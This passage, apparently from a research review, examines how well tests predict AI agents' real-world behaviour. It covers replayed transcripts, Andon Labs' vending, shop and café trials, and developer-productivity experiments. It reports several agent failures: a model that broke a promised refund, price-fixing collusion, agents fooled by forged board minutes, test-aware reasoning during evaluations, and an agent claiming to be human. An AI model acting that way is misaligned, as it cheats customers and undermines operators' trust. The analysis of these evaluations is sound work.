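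The largest errors were traced to differences between the replay software and the live product. Even when GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, the rates differed from those in real use. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the error.

### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's next step may depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated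 run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI used this method before releasing Astra, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the ranking of the two models, but the exclusion cannot remove cases in which a model was aware of the test but its reasoning didn't show it.

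### New tools, new users and rare failures

Past records contain only the tasks people gave to earlier models. If a company lets its agent make payments for the first time, it has no payment requests to replay. External overlap then fails, and replaying more old conversations does not help. Williams and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not show that forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

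The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so a bank could not assume that its employees resemble the users it studied. Use also changes over time. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

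Replays can easily miss rare failures. If a disaster happens once in every 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one. Researchers can sample riskier conversations more often and correct the estimate afterwards, but this does not help if the failure requires a tool that the old conversations lacked.

AI companies rarely share private conversations with outside evaluators, so Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private records. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more. WildChat consists of chats, so these figures do not show how well public records would predict the behaviour of agents that use tools.

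## An AI shopkeeper in simulation, offices, a newsroom and a street shop

Old records are little use for testing an agent on a job no agent has done before, such as running a shop. Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco, has tested agents on this job in a simulation, offices, a newsroom and premises open to the public. The agents and their models changed over the course of these tests, so the settings alone do not explain the differences in results.

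### A simulated year of business

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business. The second version lasts a simulated year, during which the agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days' payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the company's description. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

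A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 10 for a τ-bench conversation, according to a slide from an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026). An agent that handles each step well can still fail if it loses track of what it ordered or promised months earlier.

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended the simulated year with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By the time of the talk, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, followed by the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and then GPT-5.5. That ranking predates the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models do not always score higher: Claude Fable 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, according to Andon Labs' June 2026 post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

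Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. It calculated this figure from likely sales of about $206 a day over some ten months, not from a person's run in the simulation.

The final balance also doesn't show how an agent made its money, so a shop owner who chose an agent by that score could end up with one that cheats customers. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a simulated customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". In a version with several competing machines, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later earned the most in that version, $11,182 on average, in a test where the agents also made price agreements and broke them.

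### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the test to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service.

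This shop had real customers, goods and losses, but part of it was still a simulation. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs' staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

The agent lost money mainly because it charged customers too little. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which were popular with the staff, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave discount codes to anyone who argued for one, announced that it would stop, and resumed within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For about a day it also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver goods by hand, and Anthropic never established exactly why.

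The second phase went much better, though a great deal had changed since the first. Anthropic's December report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), shows that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as it went on.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.0, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Instructions | Short brief to make a profit | Revised, with firmer prompts against discounts |
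| Requests for new products | Agent often quoted a price at once | Agent had to research price and delivery time first |
| Customer records | The agent's own notes | Customer-management software |
| Stock records | Purchase cost not always visible | Purchase cost always visible |
| Web access | Search | Better search and a browser |
| Other tools | None of these | Payment links, feedback forms, reminders |
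| Other agents | None | A "chief executive" and a designer of branded goods |
| Equipment | Cubes engraved elsewhere | Andon Labs bought a laser engraver |
| Machines | One in San Francisco | Two in San Francisco, one each in New York and London |
| Customers | Eager to win discounts | Growing tired of pressing for them |

Anthropic made these changes gradually and does not report keeping any machine on the old set-up for comparison, so the rise in profits could have come from the newer models, the visible purchase costs or customers who had stopped haggling. Anthropic's chart also combines all locations, so part of the change may reflect who was buying in New York and London.

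Anthropic thinks that making the agent follow a procedure was among the most useful changes and that the chief executive, another copy of the same model, didn't help much. After the chief executive was added, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic's conclusions are sensible readings of the records, but they rest on before-and-after comparisons, a method that overstated the savings at Opower's first ten sites by about 75%.

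A small experiment could have separated some of the causes. Suppose Anthropic had assigned each machine at random, month by month, to the old or new model and to the old or new tools, with these average weekly profits:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$50 | −$20 |
| New model | −$10 | +$60 |

In this invented example, the new model adds $40 a week with the old tools and $80 with the new ones. The model's share of the total $110 gain has no single value, because the model and the tools each make the other more effective. A firm that already has good tools should expect the $80. Even this design would have had a flaw, since goods that one version of the agent buys stay in the fridge for the next, and customers remember which tricks worked.

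The Anthropic machine had no human shopkeeper for comparison either. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better at running it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His company's own estimate suggests that a skilled person would do far better than the AI in the simulation. Both could be true, since an office fridge may offer less room for clever management than the simulated business, but finding out would require a person to run a similar fridge.

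### Seventy reporters

By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to trick the agent, so the company invited the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom to try, in an adversarial setting that Anthropic did not control. Joanna Stern, the columnist who looked after the machine, wrote an account that the Greek news site To Vima republished.

The newsroom began with the older agent on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent until it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

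After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. The new version refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter used a forged company document and minutes of a fictitious board meeting to claim that the board had suspended all profit-making. Both agents accepted this, and everything was free again. Andon Labs ended the trial after three weeks.

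This newer version resembled the one that was making money in Anthropic's offices at about the same time, so its failure in the newsroom probably had more to do with the site than with the agent. The two groups of customers had different reasons for talking to it. Anthropic's employees had used the shop for months, wanted snacks and custom goods from it, and had lost interest in tricking it. The reporters had three weeks with it, and would get free goods if they tricked it and a better story if it failed. At both sites, Anthropic wanted to find weaknesses, and the agent's losses cost the customers no money.

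The number of customers probably mattered too. One successful trick made the goods free for everybody, so the result depended on the most persuasive person in the chat, not the average one. If each person independently has a probability p of trying a trick that works, the probability that at least one of n people succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the probability is 18% for a group of ten and 76% for a group of 70. An agent could therefore look dependable in a ten-person pilot and fail in a department of 70, even if the people in both were equally honest.

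An ordinary office would differ from both sites. Most employees would have little reason to forge board minutes and might lose their jobs for it, but a thief with something to gain would not get bored as Anthropic's staff did. All seven machines that Andon Labs had installed by the summer of 2025 were at AI companies or firms close to the industry, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic adds that the newsroom's agent had fewer safeguards than the Claude models it sells, so the trial does not show how easily reporters could manipulate those models.

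In 2026 another group of journalists, about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune*, had less success trying to break a newer Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper and refused to order firearms. But it lost track of several orders among dozens of simultaneous requests, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event. The newer agent may have been harder to deceive, but the smaller group and different job could also explain the result.

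### A shop in San Francisco

By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy for the best models and wanted a harder test, according to a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It deliberately chose difficult sites, unlike Opower, whose first partners happened to be favourable ones. It signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna chooses the products and prices at the shop, Andon Market, which sells games, books, tote bags and other household items, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

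Luna started with $100,000. In August, NBC Palm Springs' *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (2026) reported losses of roughly $62,000. A month later, the news site SFGate reported that $60,000 was left, which would mean a loss of $40,000. One of the reports may have confused the money lost with the money remaining. SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), also found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

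The latest figure, $26,247.21, is harder to interpret because it has no label. It appears on the shop's tablet in a photograph from 2 December in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026). If it is the remaining balance, the shop has lost about $34,000 more since September, but it could equally be total sales. The tablet also lists the model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released only in November, so the results since April come from more than one model.

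Accounts differ on how much of the work Luna does. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes most of its decisions without human input and consults a "Board" when stuck. One of the clerks told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. Like the unrecorded invoice repairs in the earlier example, a clerk's judgment about which requests to follow can improve the result without appearing in any measure of the agent.

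Luna also needed human help with the shop's first dismissal. In August it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had lost track of its own attendance policy and needed a reminder (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The clerks are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

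### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in a residential part of Stockholm on 18 April 2026. The company found the premises, then gave the lease and about $21,000 to an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, interviewed them and opened accounts with wholesalers. The baristas make the coffee and serve the customers.

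Mona ordered supplies badly. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. She told the Associated Press that once an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no trace of having placed it (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

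Early accounts made the café's sales look better than they would later be and its spending look worse. In two weeks the café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, and the trade site PYMNTS ran the story as *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Between 50 and 80 people came each day, many out of curiosity, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). By then, less than $5,000 of the budget remained, mostly because of one-off set-up costs.

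*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI's running costs equalled or exceeded revenue. Early visitor numbers can't be compared directly with later sales, but the early takings also suggest a drop. At $10 a purchase, they would amount to about 33 purchases a day over the first two weeks. Much of the drop probably came from the novelty wearing off, which is a problem for any pilot that attracts publicity. Results from a test of a few weeks can be a poor guide to performance half a year later, even at the same site.

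No similar café with a human manager opened alongside this one, so it has no control in the usual sense, although Andon Labs calls it a "controlled experiment" (The Washington Times, 2026). Many new cafés lose money. A person with the same premises and budget might have done no better, or might have avoided most of the waste and still failed for lack of customers.

### Failures to study, but no failure rate

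Neither the shop nor the café has made a profit, but two cases are little evidence of how often such businesses would fail. Even if Andon Labs had chosen the two premises at random, a failure rate of only 22% among agent-run businesses would produce two failures out of two 5% of the time. The premises were not chosen at random, and the same company designed both agents, so the real uncertainty is larger.

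Comparing the two sites cannot show which model is better either. One business runs on Claude and the other on Gemini, but they also differ in city, trade, budget and staff. Vending-Bench can rank the models because it gives them all the same business, but it only tests how well they run that business. To find out whether the ranking holds in real shops, Andon Labs would have to randomly assign several models to many comparable shops.

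These sites do provide evidence that particular failures can happen. If one forged document fools an agent, that refutes the claim that it cannot be fooled that way. Andon Labs has already used lessons from real machines to improve its simulation. Version 2 of Vending-Bench has dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The newer trials suggest more scenarios: customers with forged authority, dozens of requests at once, orders for a kitchen that lacks the equipment, and demand that fades after the first month.

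An agent's failure rate at a site is a sum over the scenarios s:

failure rate = Σ Pr(s arises at the site) × Pr(agent fails | s)

Repeated simulation can estimate how often an agent fails in a given situation, provided that the scenarios are realistic, and records from the site show how often that situation arises. Suppose an agent accepts 10% of forged documents. At an office where one request in 2,000 comes with a forgery, it would be fooled once in 20,000 requests. In a newsroom where one request in 50 comes with a forgery, it would be fooled once in 500. A developer who has only the newsroom's result can write the scenario but can't tell how often forgeries arrive at any other office.

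Finding such scenarios in public burdens people who never agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application. It also sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, considers this unethical and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. That would protect suppliers and officials, but the trial would then measure an agent with a human checker, and its results would apply only to businesses that employ one.

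## Coding agents: from benchmark patches to developers' own work

Software development offers better evidence than Andon Labs' shops, which had no comparison group. Programs can check code automatically, projects keep a record of every change, and some developers have let researchers decide at random whether they may use AI on a task. Researchers have therefore been able to test coding tools in settings that resemble ordinary work to varying degrees, and their results differ widely.

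### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Each task is based on an issue, usually a bug report, that the project has since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to Epoch AI, a program then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass.

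Passing tests is not enough to get a change into a real project. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, also reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the code. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by agents. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted all others as rejected.

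Maintainers do not always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

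The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, even though they passed the tests. METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and about 8 minutes if it means the maintainers would accept the patch. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

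The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so we can't separate the project's standards from the reviewer's own. Someone who runs a different project has little basis for judging which of the three figures would apply to theirs.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a first review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the projects' usual automatic checks were unavailable. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

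OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been exposed to its tasks or solutions during training. A model can score well on a contaminated benchmark by reproducing a fix from its training data, but that doesn't help it fix a bug nobody has solved yet.

### One small program, 95 freelancers

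A maintainer's verdict on a patch doesn't show how much time a developer saves by using AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on that question, and people still quote a figure from it. The experiment, run in 2022, tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

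Ninety-five programmers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork took part in the experiment, and a random 45 of them got access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simplified web server in JavaScript. The task was finished when the code passed twelve tests, which the participants could see, and faster work earned higher pay. Among the 35 people in each group who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 56% (95% confidence interval, 21% to 89%).

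Peng and colleagues noted that they had not studied large projects or code quality. The exercise was also a common one, so it probably resembles much of the model's training data. Even so, the figure became a standard reference point in the early literature on AI and programming, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). The review also reports that every later study of a broader population, including trials across several companies, has found a smaller gain.

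### Sixteen developers in their own projects

METR's first trial was much closer to ordinary work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI.

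The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without it. Each issue took about two hours. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it would not help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

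Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or proposed changes, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into three. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring the time each took:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

A negative S means that AI saves time. The developers had forecast −24%, and after the trial they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. The measured result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so AI had slowed them down. The plain ratio of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%, but by chance the issues with AI allowed were slightly harder. The main estimate corrects for this using the developers' forecasts. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off than the developers,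 with average forecasts of −39% and −38%.

The Copilot participants, by contrast, had underestimated their gain, guessing 35% when the measured gain was 56%. Applying a fixed discount to developers' own estimates therefore won't make them accurate.

| | Copilot experiment | METR's first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May–June 2022 | February–June 2025 |
| People | 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan | 16 experienced open-source developers |
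| Work | One small program, the same for everyone | 246 real issues, chosen by the developers |
| Experience with the code | None | Five years on average |
| Finished when | Twelve tests passed | The developer, and usually a reviewer, was satisfied |
| Pay | More for faster work | $150 an hour |
| Change in time with AI | −56% | +19% |

In *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, Lobentanzer (2026) attributes the difference to task complexity. That is plausible, but the two studies also differ in almost everything else in the table, and neither varied complexity while holding the rest constant.

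Becker and colleagues looked for causes within their own data. Of 21 possible factors, they found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for a tool to add.
- The projects were large and complex, with over a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
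- The AI lacked knowledge about the project that nobody had written down.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other factors, such as unfamiliarity with the editor, and could not reach a conclusion on the remaining ten. Because the study had only 16 participants, any of these findings could be wrong. But several of the five factors would not apply to a small new project or to code the developer had never seen, and Becker and colleagues say that AI might save a lot of time there.

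### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and the same random assignment. It included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
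|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have slowed the returning developers down in the first trial and sped them up in the second, though both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data unreliable and only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

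The main reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

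To see how withheld tasks affect the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time for six of them by 10%, to 1.8 hours each, and for the other four by 60%, to 0.8 hours each.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14.0 | 30% |
| Six ordinary, one well suited to AI | 14 | 11.6 | 17% |
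| Six ordinary only | 12 | 10.8 | 10% |

Assigning AI by coin flip across the six ordinary tasks would correctly estimate the saving on those tasks as 10%, however many developers took part, but the developer's real saving is 30%. In Allcott's terms, external unconfoundedness fails in the second row unless the researcher has recorded which tasks suit AI. In the third row, external overlap fails too, because no tasks well suited to AI are left to measure.

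At Opower the error went the other way, because customers of the first utilities to join saved more than most. Firms that join a pilot gain an agent they did not have before, so the keenest join first. But a randomised trial requires developers who already work with agents all day to give them up half the time, so the keenest stay away. The same study design could therefore overstate the benefit of a technology when it is new and understate it once most people rely on it.

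After tasks were randomly assigned, developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the recorded times without AI are too short, and the estimate of how much time AI saves is too low. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

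The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the developers' forecasts to look for signs of this bias. AI reduced task time by about 12% where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, by 5% on the other tasks and by 6% overall. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD deliberately chose the one-hour cut-off and the assumptions to favour a large effect, and we cannot tell from the submitted tasks how the missing ones would have gone. The exercise mainly shows how easily a true saving of 20% could have been measured as 6%.

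### Transcripts, surveys and company records

METR has considered several changes to the experiment. Making it shorter and paying developers more might persuade more of them to accept random assignment. Giving everyone the same task, as in the Copilot experiment, would stop developers from choosing their tasks but make the experiment less realistic. Randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would also lead developers to withhold fewer tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join.

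METR has meanwhile turned to evidence that is easier to collect, but in which selection tends to inflate the gain. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with the coding agent Claude Code in January. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared this with the time the staff spent. By this estimate, the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person.

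METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. People turn to an agent when they expect it to help, so the records include many tasks of the kind that was missing from the second trial. Staff also used the agent for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Finally, coding takes up only part of the workday. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

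The same selection affects a larger estimate from Anthropic, in which Claude estimated that AI had cut task time by 80% across 100,000 conversations. Epoch AI made a similar estimate from the public records of OpenAI's Codex project. It calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

Surveys can reach people who would refuse to join a randomized trial. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work. Seven respondents said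 AI had multiplied their value by ten or more. METR could check the public output of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

Company records don't rely on self-reports, but they again raise the problem of what to count. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. The METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

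METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's assessors had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic is also an unusual site because it builds coding agents, and its staff know the tools better than almost anyone.

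OpenAI has published success rates for the work its researchers hand to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved code for running models. The 46% figure would badly mislead a firm whose work resembles the last group, and even a firm with the same mix of work as OpenAI couldn't use it to tell how much time agents save.

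### How long a result lasts

All of these figures describe models that developers soon replaced. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have more than tripled in the six months between the start of METR's second trial and its publication.

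Multiplying an old trial's result by this growth would not give a valid update, because task length on a benchmark and time saved at work are different quantities and can diverge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the task length that models complete 80% of the time with company data on real work. The benchmark-based figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Different definitions of a task may explain some of that gap, but it is far too wide for one measure to be converted into the other.

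Agents' success rates can also change quickly within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This may understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work as they got better.

The comparison group changes as well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. The interviewees reported that models changed in the middle of a study, users kept getting more skilled, and the meaning of working without AI shifted. Suppose a developer needs 100 minutes for a task by hand and 80 with an agent, a saving of 20%. A year later, a better agent cuts the time to 60 minutes, but the developer is out of practice and would need 120 by hand. The saving is now 50%, but it would be 40%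 against the original 100 minutes, so a third of the increase comes from the developer getting slower.

An effect can fade even if the tool stays the same. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study of projects that adopted Cursor. Their pace of work rose in the first two months, while the code kept getting more complex and produced more automatic warnings. A two-month pilot would have shown the faster pace but missed most of the increase in complexity and warnings.

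One remedy that Paskov and colleagues collected is to freeze the model version for the length of a trial. This keeps the treatment constant, but by the end the results may apply to an agent that nobody uses any more. Another is a standard library of tasks to rerun whenever a new model appears. A company could build one from its own resolved issues, have its own maintainers judge the patches, and run the expensive randomised trial only when the results change a lot. It would need to keep the tasks private, or they could end up in training data as SWE-bench Verified's did.

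## AI assistants tried in several hospitals and companies

Most evidence on AI tools at more than one organisation concerns assistants, which draft or suggest something for a person to use, and prediction tools, which estimate a risk. Most randomised trials of agents have taken place within a single company. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one that the Chinese retailer Alibaba ran in August 2024, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, the treatment group supervised an agent on the chats it could take and handled the rest themselves, while the control group handled all their chats themselves. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers.

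Alibaba's result may depend on how the company pays its workers. They earned the same for an eligible chat whether or not the agent had handled it, so letting the agent work didn't reduce their pay. Staff at a call centre that paid only for chats they handled themselves might interrupt the agent more often.

Two newer trials also involve one employer each. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) is a registered trial comparing agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and Microsoft's standard office assistant. About 2,000 of one large company's roughly 7,000 employees were expected to volunteer. In *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), a trial due to run until July 2027, staff at a consulting firm train their own agents. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that firms willing to run field experiments tend to be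 large and well-resourced, so the experiments leave out the smaller workplaces where most people work.

*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai randomly assigned 8,240 patients with bone, joint or muscle problems to ordinary care or to doctors advised by an AI system. The trial ran from September 2025 to April 2026. A trial this large at one site gives a precise result for that hospital, but it doesn't show how much the result would change at another. The best evidence on that comes from simpler tools that many organisations have installed.

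### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it, and guessing scores 0.5.

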